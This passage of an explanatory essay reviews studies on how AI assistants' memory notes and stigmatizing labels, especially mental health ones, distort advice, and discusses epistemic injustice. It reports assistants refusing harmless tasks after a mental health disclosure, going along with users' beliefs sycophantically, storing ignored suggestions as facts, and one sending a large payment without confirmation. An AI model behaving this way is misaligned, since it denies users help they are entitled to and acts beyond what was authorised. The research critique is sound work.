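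The experiment doesn't isolate tone as cleanly as the researchers claim. They kept vital signs and laboratory results identical, but other facts changed. In the neutral note, the man with sickle cell disease has about 8 to 10 pain crises a year, while in the other he is described as "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor. Later, he seems distressed in the neutral note but swears at a nurse in the other. A careful reader might respond to some of these differences even if both notes were worded neutrally.

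More care is also not always better. In the sickle cell case, the largest dose of a strong opioid scored highest, for a man who was asleep but easy to wake when the last note was written. The scores are therefore evidence that the wording moved the models in a consistent direction, but not that the higher-scoring choice was always right.

The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire that measures how much clinicians like, respect and trust a patient. Every model's answers became more negative in all four conditions. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that stigma damages the model's internal picture of the patient even when the treatment decision doesn't change. The result may show only that a model asked to answer as a clinician can predict what a clinician who wrote such a note would think.

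The study tested two remedies, each on the model that had shown the most bias for a given condition. The first was to let the model reason at length before deciding. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and it helped less when a note contained many stigmatizing phrases. The main experiment had switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so it probably overstates the bias in models that reason first.

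The second remedy was to ask the model to rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from the rewrite. This worked less well than reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models were bad at recognising stigmatizing language but still responded to it. But their instructions required the rewrite to keep every clinically important fact, so a missed appointment or an overused prescription would remain. If part of the effect came from those facts, better wording could not have removed that part.

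None of the four conditions is psychiatric, and Huang and colleagues list psychiatric disorders among those that still need testing.

### A disclosure unrelated to the task

A label can reduce the help users get, even when they aren't asking about their health. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are models that use tools such as search to carry out tasks. The test included 176 harmless tasks, so it could measure *benign refusals*, or refusals of harmless requests.

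Yildirim gave each model every task in three forms. The first contained only the task. The second began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films and sometimes travels. The third added one sentence to the biography: "I have a mental health condition." Comparing the second and third forms separates the effect of the disclosure from the effect of having a biography at all.

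| Model | Task only | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

The table shows benign refusals for the three models that the disclosure affected most. For Opus, the biography, which described a job and some hobbies, added 10.2 percentage points (18 tasks), and the disclosure added another 8.0 points (14 tasks). In the other five models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2), the disclosure changed benign refusals by about one point or less. Newer models have since replaced the best of these eight.

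Yildirim then corrected for the number of models. A result counts as significant by the usual standard if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. But in eight independent tests with no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

The correction deals with this by converting each p-value into a q-value, which takes the other tests into account. When one result is much stronger than the rest, its p-value is in effect multiplied by the number of tests. The disclosure's effect on Opus had a p-value of about 0.013, which became a q-value of 0.100, above the 0.05 threshold. The biography's effect remained significant for both Opus and Haiku. The biography and disclosure together also had a significant effect on both models, but that doesn't show how much the disclosure contributed.

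Missing the threshold doesn't rule out an effect of the disclosure on Opus. An increase of 14 refusals in 176 tasks would matter to users if it were real, and a larger set of tasks could show whether it is. The claim that mentioning a mental health condition makes models refuse harmless requests is plausible but unproven.

An agent can also give less help without refusing. A second model, GPT-4o, scored how fully each agent completed its task. Opus averaged 59.5% on the harmless tasks alone, 50.7% with the biography and 44.6% with the disclosure. As with refusals, the disclosure's own effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the eight models.

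In a smaller test with DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet, the disclosure significantly lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Sonnet. Their p-values were almost the same as in the earlier test, but they now counted as significant because the correction for multiple comparisons covered three models instead of eight.

That smaller test also replaced the mental health disclosure with "a chronic health condition" or "a physical disability". Neither significantly changed any of the three models' scores on the harmless tasks. Yildirim takes this as a hint that mental health has a specific effect. But in direct comparisons between the disclosures, the only significant difference in scores on these tasks was between mental and chronic health conditions in DeepSeek. The test also left out Opus, the model whose refusals had risen most.

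Yildirim suggests that models might treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and apply stricter safety rules. The same change could come from a filter that reacts to certain words, or from the biography changing how much weight the model gives to the instructions. Yildirim's explanation can't account for the effect of the biography, which describes a project coordinator who likes films and doesn't suggest vulnerability.

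Refusals of the harmful tasks, which the companies want, generally rose too. DeepSeek refused 47.7% of these tasks without a biography, 56.8% with one and 61.9% with the disclosure. After correction, the disclosure's own effect was again not significant for any model. If this effect is real, a system that removed it might lose some protection along with the unnecessary refusals.

The refusal rates may not be typical of everyday use. The harmless tasks are counterparts of malicious ones, and Opus refused more than a quarter of them when given no information about the user, so many probably looked suspicious. The disclosure also came immediately before the task, in the user's own message. It might have less effect as one line in a long list of memory notes. A more specific disclosure, such as "has bipolar disorder", might have a greater effect.

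### Notes about another part of the user's life

Two choices by Pulipaka and colleagues pushed up the 53% median failure rate for irrelevant notes in *PersistBench*.

The 200 test cases came from an automated search. One model proposed a set of notes and a question, three others answered, and another judged how badly the notes had distorted the answers. A search program then varied the cases, concentrating on those that produced the most distortion. The researchers tried the best candidates on three more models and had people check that every case was realistic.

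The second was that a model failed a case if any one of its three answers was bad. If every answer had the same 22% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one failure in three would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^3 \approx 53\%$$

Some cases are harder than others, so the failure rate for a single answer could be anywhere from about 22% to 53%. Pulipaka and colleagues count a case as a failure if any answer fails, because misusing a note even once can have serious consequences.

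GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the cases, and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering failed 91%. Both models are now old. A low failure rate doesn't show that a model uses its notes well, because it may be ignoring them. GPT-4o failed only 13% of these cases, but it also failed 53% of a separate set in which the notes were useful. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the first set and 2% of the second, so a model can use its notes when they help without often misusing them when they don't.

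To test whether the notes caused the failures, the researchers swapped them at random between cases. Failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original levels. The highest failure rate, 61%, occurred when a health question was paired with notes about the user's education and formative experiences.

Filtering the notes reduced one kind of failure but increased another. When the software inserted only notes whose meaning was very close to the question, the average failure rate with irrelevant notes fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97% because the filter removed nearly all the notes. Having another model choose the notes had smaller effects. It cut the failure rate with irrelevant notes to 31% and raised failures to use helpful notes from 19% to 27%.

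Neither kind of filter would help the user on the stairs much, because a note about panic attacks is relevant to chest tightness and a good filter should keep it. The danger is that the model gives the note too much weight. *PersistBench* doesn't measure this, so a model could pass all of these cases and still tell the user to try a breathing exercise.

A second part of *PersistBench* comes closer to that danger. It tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should give an objective answer. The notes in this part contain the user's beliefs or identity, and the median failure rate was nearly 98%. Health questions had the lowest average failure rate, at 89%. The researchers searched for these cases in the same way, so these rates are inflated too. Still, they suggest that if someone once told an assistant that their chest trouble is "always nerves", the model might go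 along with that explanation because it is the user's own.

Models also add details that are not in any note. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models by giving them a few facts about an invented user and asking for personalised text. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user went beyond the evidence. Some tasks required imagination, so a typical answer to a health question may contain fewer such claims. But if the software saves one, a later conversation will start with a label that the user never supplied.

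### Support in the weeks after a crisis

Most of these experiments end after one answer. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) followed an assistant with memory through 60 conversations with each simulated user. They built 1,584 simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people, who donated a median of 364 conversations each, and varied the users' moods, ways of speaking and levels of health knowledge. Qwen 3-8B, a small model, played the user, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, played the assistant.

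Halfway through the simulation, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In some simulations the user never mentioned it again, and in others they returned to it up to three times. A comparison group had no crisis. There were 14,256 simulations in total. The assistant could save and delete dated facts about the user after each conversation, much as commercial assistants do.

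The researchers worked with three mental health professionals to define when advice was well timed. Advice was premature if it pushed long-term plans on someone who still needed immediate help. It was lagging if the assistant kept offering short-term ways to cope after the user had shown they were ready to move on. Language models did the labelling, and people checked samples.

When users didn't return to the crisis, 20.8% of the assistant's advice was premature. This fell to 14.9% when they did, presumably because they had given the assistant more information about how they were. Premature advice was also about three times as common in the period after the most acute phase (7.4%) as in similar calm stretches of the same simulation (2.3%).

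Lagging advice, which responds to a user's earlier state, is the closest result to overshadowing. It was most common after an anxiety crisis. When users who didn't mention that crisis again were ready for longer-term support, 41.6% of the advice they received still addressed their earlier state. In the comparison between anxiety crises and calm stretches, the rates were 25.9% and 12.2%, respectively. Min and colleagues suggest that the assistant had trouble telling everyday stress from renewed distress. If so, an assistant with a note about a user's panic attacks might mistake ordinary worries for the start of another attack.

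But the study can't show that a stored note caused the lag, because it didn't test the assistant on the same later messages with its memory of the crisis removed. The comparison group had never had a crisis. The assistant may instead have been slow to recognise recovery in what the users were writing. The crisis was also always real within the simulation, so the study didn't test what happens to someone with a mistaken label.

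The assistant rarely said anything plainly harmful. In 1.8% of sessions it gave advice that the clinicians considered unproductive, but it often left out support they expected, such as following up or helping to plan next steps. The omission rate was 82.7% for anxiety, 61.4% for self-harm and 59.3% for suicidal thoughts when users didn't bring up the crisis again, and 66.8%, 38.3% and 30.8% when they did.

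These omissions are a reason not to judge memory only by the times it hinders the assistant. An assistant has to remember a crisis to follow up on it, and one that dropped the subject would avoid overshadowing but leave some people without help. Min and colleagues point out that an unprompted check-in could prevent a relapse or be an unwanted reminder. Their study can't show which is more common because its users were simulated.

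### A real flag over months

Researchers have directly tested labels inside a single prompt. In the experiments on trauma, wording and disclosure, they wrote the label themselves and placed it near the question. *PersistBench* used more realistic lists of notes, and Pulipaka and colleagues found similar failure rates when they put 150 of the questions at the end of longer conversations. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also uses a constructed scenario, in which an old anxiety note leads an assistant to overlook new symptoms. None of these label tests used the models that now run the main assistants.

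No published study appears to have followed a real flag in a real user's account for months and checked how the assistant handled that person's later complaints. The simulations by Min and colleagues come closest. OpenAI's tests of safety summaries covered several conversations, but they were also built to imitate risky situations.

Results from a single prompt may exaggerate the effect, because a real note about panic attacks could be one line among dozens and might not reach the model at all. They may also underestimate it, because over several months the software can copy the note, drop its date or add a guess to it. A test with a fixed script also can't detect changes in what users say. For example, someone who has had three symptoms attributed to panic may not mention a fourth.

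A study of real accounts would also need to know what was wrong with the user. Wislocki and colleagues could count mistakes because they had written the cases and knew the right diagnosis. OpenAI has the conversations, but it usually wouldn't know whether the tightness on the stairs turned out to be heart disease.

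## Why a wrong label is hard to shed

A wrong label can survive for months because an assistant with memory builds on its own earlier answers. The label shapes an answer, the software saves a note about that conversation, and the next time the user writes, the model finds two notes that agree. The second note exists only because of the first, but its wording doesn't show this.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it calls self-reinforcing error. A program relies on an online service that fails to respond a few times, perhaps only because it is busy. The program records the failure and avoids the service from then on. The service may soon be working again, but the program can't detect this without calling it.

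The error can also reappear in new notes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a stored mistake shapes an AI agent's actions, and the agent then draws new lessons from the record of those actions, reproducing the mistake. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a system carries a false claim forward each time it rewrites its memory from the previous version. A profile that a background process keeps revising, like ChatGPT's, could preserve a wrong label in the same way.

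### One user, four conversations

The following conversations are invented, and continue the example of the user on the stairs.

| Conversation | What the user writes | Note saved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March | Thinks they had a couple of panic attacks while moving house last spring, and asks how to sleep before a big day | "User has panic attacks." |
| June | Their chest goes tight on the stairs | "User gets chest tightness from panic." |
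| July | The tightness is back and feels nothing like the panic attacks, and could the assistant please stop bringing up anxiety | "User worries about physical symptoms and gets frustrated when anxiety comes up." |
| September | Is it normal to need two rests on the way up to a third-floor flat? | "User avoids exertion because of anxiety." |

In June, the assistant says the user's chest symptoms sound like panic and suggests a breathing exercise, and the user doesn't reply. In July, it apologises and recommends keeping a diary of stressful moments. By September, the user has stopped mentioning their chest because mentioning it hadn't helped. The assistant finds three notes that point to anxiety and suggests gradually building up confidence on the stairs.

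Together, the four notes look like the history of an anxiety disorder. Only the first is based on something the user said about having panic attacks, and it overstates what they said. The other three record the assistant's interpretation. Meanwhile, the user has gone from a tight chest to needing two rests, which should have made a heart problem seem more likely. Each note is a plausible summary of its conversation, so someone checking them one at a time might approve them all.

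### Guesses that return as facts about the user

The June note made the assistant's suggestion look like something it knew. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies a similar mistake. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking the user first. The user agrees in one version and changes the subject in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it without asking only if the user agreed.

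The researchers tested two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two different language models. When the assistants kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. They also carried out ignored proposals 4 to 14 percentage points more often with memory on than with it off.

These proposals were about things like sales pitches, and a model may be more careful with a guess about someone's health. But it would have many chances to make the mistake. In WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, users didn't respond to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals.

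Giving the model the whole original conversation did little to help. Even then, the best of four models acted correctly in both versions of a scenario only 14% of the time. One model's score rose from 13% to 49% with a separate record of who had proposed what and whether the user had accepted it, combined with a check before the assistant acted. For the June conversation, such a record would show that the assistant suggested panic and the user didn't answer.

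### Questions that the assistant doesn't ask

In June, the assistant could have asked whether the tightness went away when the user rested. The note about panic made that question seem unnecessary, so the assistant never recorded an answer that might have contradicted the note.

A risk flag can have the same effect. Suppose a user with toothache asks about paracetamol, and a mistaken flag for suicide risk leads the assistant to give a crisis line instead of a dose. If the user then closes the chat, the assistant's record will show a flagged person asking about a drug that is dangerous in overdose, without mentioning the toothache.

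Liao and colleagues propose storing several possible explanations, each with its own probability. A memory that listed both panic and a heart problem would at least remind the assistant to ask. When a new observation supports an explanation, their system raises its probability from $p$ to

$$p' = \min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence, from 0 to 1. The system had the best average results on tests of long conversations and simulated household tasks, but the formula treats every supporting observation as new evidence. If the probability of panic starts at 0.5, and the software counts the assistant's own replies in June and July as support with a strength of 0.5 each, the probability rises to 0.75 and then to 0.875. So storing probabilities doesn't by itself stop the software from counting the same evidence more than once.

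### Irritation, silence and rewording

In the example, the assistant treated the user's July request to stop talking about anxiety as another sign of anxiety. Some evidence about how models record irritation partly contradicts this step.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models small computer chores, such as deleting an old file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user pushed back with a remark like "you don't need to keep asking me." The model then wrote a note for future sessions. Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes recorded the remark as a standing rule. In one later test, a model with such a note sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account without asking.

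These models gave the remark too much weight, but they treated it as true and became less cautious. By analogy, a model might save the July request as "User does not want anxiety mentioned." That could help if the assistant also stopped assuming anxiety. If it kept the assumption and only stopped mentioning it, the user would have less chance to object.

The same researchers tested the effect of notes written after a request for emotional support. In one case, a user who had just failed an exam asked for kindness that evening, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote notes about leading with warmth and validation. In a new session, the user asked for comments on a probability calculation that contained an error. The model missed the error in 2 of 10 attempts without a note, but missed it with 9 of the 10 notes tested. The researchers picked this example because it was striking. Across 992 incorrect solutions,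 notes from such requests raised the share of missed errors from 15.6% to 21.8%.

One bad evening can therefore affect answers about something unrelated. Liang and colleagues designed their tests to provoke such failures, and they say the results don't measure how often the failures occur in real use. They also didn't test whether models record annoyance as a symptom, so the July note is a guess about what a model might write.

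The evidence about silence is better than the evidence about rewording. Chen and colleagues found assistants recording proposals as facts when users had ignored them. Rewording could cause trouble because someone who asks about the same symptom in several ways can seem to be seeking reassurance, which is common in health anxiety, when they may just not have received a useful answer.

### Three rounds of MemEvoBench

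*MemEvoBench* tests what happens when a model's replies become part of its memory. One of its 36 risk types is "historical label fixation", in which an assistant treats early, tentative impressions as stable diagnoses even though the current symptoms are very different. In its example, a user has had anxiety on record for a couple of years. Lately they have been sleeping little without feeling tired, and have had bursts of productivity and very fast talking followed by crashes. When they ask to expand their usual coping strategies, the assistant agrees. The new symptoms can be signs of bipolar disorder, so the user needs a new assessment.

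The main test has 108 cases, each with a prepared memory of three misleading entries and two correct ones. A model wrote the entries, with instructions that the correct ones must not expose the flaw in the others. The model under test then answers three related questions in three rounds, and the software adds each reply to the memory. In some runs, another model plays a biased user who complains about cautious answers and praises risky ones. A judge model decides whether each answer is safe.

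The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over nine models.

| Setup | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary instructions, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Correction tool | 38% | 36% | 35% |
| Correction tool, biased feedback | 39% | 46% | 50% |

Without biased feedback, the answers did not become steadily less safe as replies accumulated, which counts against the simplest version of the loop. However, the rounds are hard to compare because each uses a different question, and two of the models gave more unsafe answers in the later rounds even with no memory. Comparing the same round with and without feedback is more reliable, and by round 3 the feedback had added about ten percentage points.

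In a case of label fixation, the biased user would be someone pleased to hear that it's only anxiety. This is realistic, since most people would rather hear that than be sent for tests. But the benchmark doesn't include a user who objects to the label, as the user on the stairs did in July.

The correction tool let the model rewrite misleading entries before answering, and it roughly halved the share of unsafe answers in the first round. Models with this tool could also search the web, so the benefit may come partly from the search. Instructing models to reject unsafe advice in memory reduced the share of unsafe answers to 56%. The correction tool became less effective as biased feedback accumulated. It would probably help less with a personal label, because a web search can show that a forum post about headaches is wrong, but the model has to ask the user to find out whether they have panic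 attacks.

The researchers built the memories to mislead, so these figures don't measure how often wrong labels mislead assistants in real use. The totals cover seven domains, including food safety, driving and customer refunds, and *MemEvoBench* doesn't report mental health separately. Only 12 of the 108 cases concern mental health, and three of those test historical label fixation. The nine models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best ones.

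### When memory corrects itself

The loop can end if the user says outright that a label is wrong and the software records this. Some memory systems, such as Mem0, compare each new fact with similar stored ones and can update or delete the old entry. *HabitusMem* (2026) compared two ways of writing notes about users' changing preferences. Notes in a structured format recorded the user's retraction in all ten test cases, while matched plain-text notes recorded it in none. Ten cases is a small sample, and taking back a preference is simpler than disputing a diagnosis, but the result suggests that a note needs a place to record that the user has withdrawn a statement.

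People often reveal a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop assuming that they can cycle. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded correctly 55.2% of the time. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, it was right in 92% of cases if the researchers asked directly whether the old one still held, but in only 30% if the question took the old fact for granted. A user who has heard several times that their symptoms are panic may well ask what else helps with panic, which takes the wrong label for granted.

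Chao and colleagues also examined a memory system called LightMem to see where updates failed. When new evidence came in, the system found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for change. The researchers' prototype checks whether older notes still hold whenever it saves a new one. A language model scored 68% with the prototype and 8.7% without it.

A model can also use its own knowledge to correct a false record. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models repeatedly answered questions from a store of records and added their answers to it. False records could be outnumbered but not removed. Of 220 runs that started with 90% false records, 173 ended with a mostly false store and 39 with a mostly true one. In tests with real facts, such as capital cities, models given only false records copied them 71% of the time when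 their own knowledge of the fact was weak and 41% when it was strong. A model has no knowledge of its own about whether a particular user has panic attacks, so a wrong personal label is probably among the harder errors to correct.

In the same experiments, checking records early helped more than the same amount of checking later. A filter that admitted only records consistent with the rest of the store made things worse, because it protected the false records, which were the majority. The correction step in Bi-Mem, Mao and colleagues' system, carries a similar risk. In their example, a user who likes mild food asks for spicy recipes for one dinner with friends, and the software infers that they prefer spicy food when eating out. Comparing that conclusion with the overall portrait of the user corrects the mistake, because the portrait is right. If the portrait described an anxious person,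 the same step could add anxiety to an accurate note about chest tightness.

Users can also delete a wrong label themselves. Removing the whole memory can help. In the first round of *MemEvoBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in 67% of cases with the misleading memory and 27% without any memory. Deleting a single note may help much less, because copies of the label can remain elsewhere. If the user on the stairs searched the four notes for "panic" and deleted the results, the notes from July and September would remain. No published experiment appears to have tested how well deleting individual notes works in a commercial assistant.

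## Whether a flagged user is wronged by being believed less

A stored label can harm a user by leading an assistant to give bad advice. If the label also makes the assistant give less weight to what the user says, some philosophers would consider that a separate wrong, even when the advice turns out to be right.

### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. In one of her examples, a white police officer stops a Black driver and asks whether he owns the car. The driver truthfully says yes, but the officer doesn't believe him because of his race. Fricker holds that the officer has wronged the driver as someone who knows things and can tell them to others, whatever happens next.

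Under Fricker's definition, someone who disbelieves a known liar does no injustice, and neither does a listener who makes an honest mistake. The disbelief has to come from a prejudice against a social group, usually a prejudice that the listener is unaware of and that resists contrary evidence. She was most concerned with "tracker" prejudices, which follow a person from one part of life into others.

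*Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (Kidd and Carel, 2016) applies Fricker's account to people with chronic physical illnesses. It argues that others often assume ill people are too upset or confused to describe their own condition. If a patient then gives a clear account, the listener can attribute it to a good day. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) argues that psychiatric patients are even more exposed to this kind of disbelief. Doctors are trained to trust test results over what patients tell them, but psychiatry has almost no such tests, so a diagnosis depends mainly on what patients say and how they behave. An AI assistant similarly has to judge a user's condition mainly from what the user tells it.

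Pelletier, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Recovery Mentors as continuing professional development trainers*, treat this kind of injustice as a cause of diagnostic overshadowing. However, their paper reports on a training day for health workers in Quebec and does not test the link. The student experiment with the old prostate operation suggests that overshadowing can also happen without any loss of credibility.

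### Reporting a symptom

Suppose a user writes that their chest tightens when they climb stairs. An assistant with a note about the user's panic attacks could accept this description and still think panic is the more likely cause. It would treat the user as less credible only if it doubted the description itself, for instance by assuming that anxious people exaggerate.

The two can be separated mathematically. Let $H$ be a heart problem, $S$ the fact that the tightness really does start on the stairs, and $R$ the user's report that it does. If the report matters only as evidence of $S$, then

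$$P(H \mid R) = P(H \mid S)\,P(S \mid R) + P(H \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S \mid R)$$

The note about panic attacks properly affects $P(H \mid S)$, which was 43% in the earlier invented example with the note counted once. Suppose that exertion brings on the tightness in 60% of heart cases and 10% of anxiety cases, the same 6:1 ratio as before. Then $P(H \mid \text{not } S)$ is about 5%. If the assistant is 95% sure that the user is right about the stairs bringing on the tightness, the probability of a heart problem is 41%. If the note makes it only 50% sure, the probability falls to 24%.

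A history of panic is a poor reason to doubt someone's report of a tight chest, because anxious people can notice that as well as anyone. Still, the word "anxious" can make a person less likely to be believed. *The unheard path*, a paper about unpaid carers, describes a former nurse whom a doctor treated as an anxious mother. "Anxious" made her seem likely to worry over nothing, and "mother" obscured her professional knowledge.

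*The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* describes a similar change in how people treated Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional. During a period of mental distress, he told colleagues about his reactions to a psychiatric drug, and they took him less seriously than before. This comparison is better than most because the same person was speaking before and after, although we have only his account of what his colleagues thought.

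### Complaining about the assistant

When the user asks the assistant to stop bringing up anxiety, they are claiming that it has been doing so, which anyone could check against the conversation. If the software saves only that the user gets frustrated, it turns a criticism of the assistant into a fact about the user. Fricker calls this kind of harm epistemic objectification, in which the listener learns from the person only by observing them, as one would read a thermometer.

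*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington et al., 2026) reports a similar case from interviews with 12 disabled Americans. One participant, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, needs people to give feedback constructively. When the participant asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit their needs, it suggested, in effect, learning to take criticism better. The participant agreed that the answer was on topic and said that people had often told them the same thing, but the assistant had treated a stated need as a weakness to overcome.

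### Challenging the label

If the user says, "I never had panic attacks, I was asking about my sister," the assistant can't use the label as a reason to doubt them, because the label is what they are disputing. The assistant could have other reasons for doubt, such as the wording of the original message.

Crichton and colleagues describe a young man on a psychiatric ward in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader. The consultant took this as a grandiose delusion and therefore as evidence of psychosis, but the claim turned out to be true.

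A person can't challenge a label they don't know about. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) discusses American software that estimates how likely patients are to misuse opioid painkillers. The software gave a mistakenly high score to a woman with severe abdominal pain from endometriosis. A hospital discharged her without explanation while she was still unwell, and her gynaecologist stopped treating her. She had not known the score existed. Such scores can rise because a patient travels a long way to a pharmacy or sees several doctors, which may only mean that they live in a rural area or have a complicated illness.

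The company behind the software says its scores should support medical decisions, not replace them. But doctors who prescribe opioids to flagged patients risk being labelled overprescribers and even losing their licences. A doctor could therefore believe a patient's account of the pain and still refuse the prescription, so a refusal doesn't always mean the doctor disbelieves the patient.

Pozzi calls the case *hermeneutical injustice*, Fricker's term for what happens when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their experience or explain it to others. On this view, the software determines what counts as a risk of addiction, and neither doctor nor patient can question it. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. A user with a mistaken safety summary could similarly be unable to explain why ChatGPT had become so careful with them.

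### What people stop saying

People who expect others to misunderstand them may leave things out. The philosopher Kristie Dotson named this *testimonial smothering* in 2011. In her account, speakers say only what they think the audience can handle, because the subject is risky to raise and the audience has already shown a harmful ignorance of it.

Psychiatric patients have good reason to withhold some symptoms. According to Crichton and colleagues, patients who know the system become reluctant to mention psychotic symptoms because doing so could lead to a diagnosis or to detention and forced medication. If they mention the symptoms anyway, a psychiatrist may conclude that they are too ill to hide them.

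In 2023, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed 85 people, 36 of whom had experienced mental ill-health themselves. Participants described health workers who called patients hypochondriacs, accused them of being uncooperative or refused to examine them. Participants also felt that a person with a psychiatric diagnosis needed more proof than others, such as a blood test, before a doctor would take a physical symptom seriously. A care worker described a man whose small tumour was found only because he persisted until another doctor listened.

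Participants said such experiences led some people to avoid doctors or treat themselves. Others came to doubt their own sense of what was happening in their bodies, which could make them ignore a symptom or worry about it more. In Austria, some participants thought shared electronic records would help professionals work together, but others advised patients to opt out of them. A mental health professional in Spain sometimes gave patients a note for their family doctor saying a symptom didn't seem psychiatric. The note may well have helped, but the need for it suggests that the patient's word alone was not enough.

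The participant who felt they had no chance with the youth welfare office or the courts said they could see people's attitude change once the diagnosis came out, and that others attributed whatever they did to the personality disorder. If this was prejudice, it was the kind Fricker calls a tracker prejudice, which follows a person from one area of life to another. An assistant's notes could spread such a prejudice further, because the same assistant may help someone describe a pain, dispute a bill and write a statement for a custody hearing.

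These interviews record how people experienced their treatment, not what the staff were thinking. Schäfer and colleagues also recruited partly through mental health services and charities, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

Interviews with assistant users by Taheri and colleagues had more mixed results. Six of the 12 found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell a person, often because they thought the assistant wouldn't judge them. One said rideshare drivers had cancelled after learning that their passenger was blind. An assistant may be a relief for people used to reactions like that.

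Three others told assistants less than they would tell someone they trusted, mainly because they worried about what the company would do with the information. This is ordinary caution about privacy, not the smothering Dotson describes. The participant with multiple sclerosis came closer to smothering, because they used ChatGPT without an account so that it couldn't build a picture of them and judge them.

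Another participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. The assistant began reminding the participant to have a caregiver loosen the cap on their water bottle, even when no caregiver was there. The participant eventually stopped correcting it and scrolled past the reminder, so the assistant had no sign that anything was wrong. However, nobody in the study reported that they had stopped mentioning a diagnosis because an assistant had mishandled it.

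### Whether a program can commit the wrong

Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, doubt that many of the medical cases are testimonial injustice. Fricker's definition requires a prejudice, and the published cases rarely show one. The consultant in Munich may simply have made a mistake, since most people who say such a thing on a psychiatric ward are probably not related to a head of state. Doctors also ignore some of what patients tell them because it isn't medically relevant, so a patient may feel unheard even though the doctor isn't prejudiced against them.

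Nielsen and colleagues found no study that measured how common testimonial injustice is in healthcare, and no agreed test for identifying it. They propose investigating both the patient's experience and the doctor's prejudices. Testimonial injustice would be even harder to identify with an AI assistant, because a program may have no attitudes to investigate.

One reply is that a program can pass on other people's prejudices. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) argue that language models learn prejudices from their training text and repeat them to a huge audience, which they call amplified testimonial injustice. It also depends on people giving the machine too much credibility and trusting its answer over the word of the person it concerns. For example, a relative who reads an assistant's summary describing the user as anxious may believe it over the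 user's own account. However, Kay and colleagues discuss generated content in general, not what happens when a model reads notes about the person it is talking to.

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models treat people differently according to group. The researchers added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the beginning of social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts, then had six models reply to each version. They removed posts that already mentioned such an identity, so nothing in the posts connected the distress to it.

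The models were about equally likely to recognise suicide risk and offer crisis resources whichever identity the writer disclosed, but some of them explained the distress differently. In one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 8.7% of replies to writers with a marginalised identity and 0.3% of replies to those with a majority one. For immigrants, the figure was 34%. In one pair of replies, a model listed "financial worries" among a White writer's troubles, but listed "your immigration status" instead when the same writer said they were an immigrant.

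These replies were sympathetic and contained no accusations of lying, but they replaced part of the writer's account with a story about the writer's group. Goel and colleagues call this *compassionate othering*, a term from research on how medical students describe refugee patients. An assistant that kindly tells the user on the stairs how frightening panic can be would be doing something similar.

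Across all six models, only 1.9% of replies to marginalised writers in one set of posts and 3.6% in the other attributed the writer's distress to their identity. A model labelled the replies, and a researcher who checked 50 agreed with 49 of the labels. Some of the explanations may have been true, since immigration status does cause distress. The experiment did not test psychiatric labels, and a diagnosis is more relevant to distress than an identity is.

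Another reply places the responsibility on the people who build the system. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of the literature, notes that human experts have duties to be truthful and to justify their beliefs, while an AI system has none. Even if a program can't owe the user anything, its designers can, because they decide whether a note includes a date, whether the software saves it without being asked, and whether the user can correct it.

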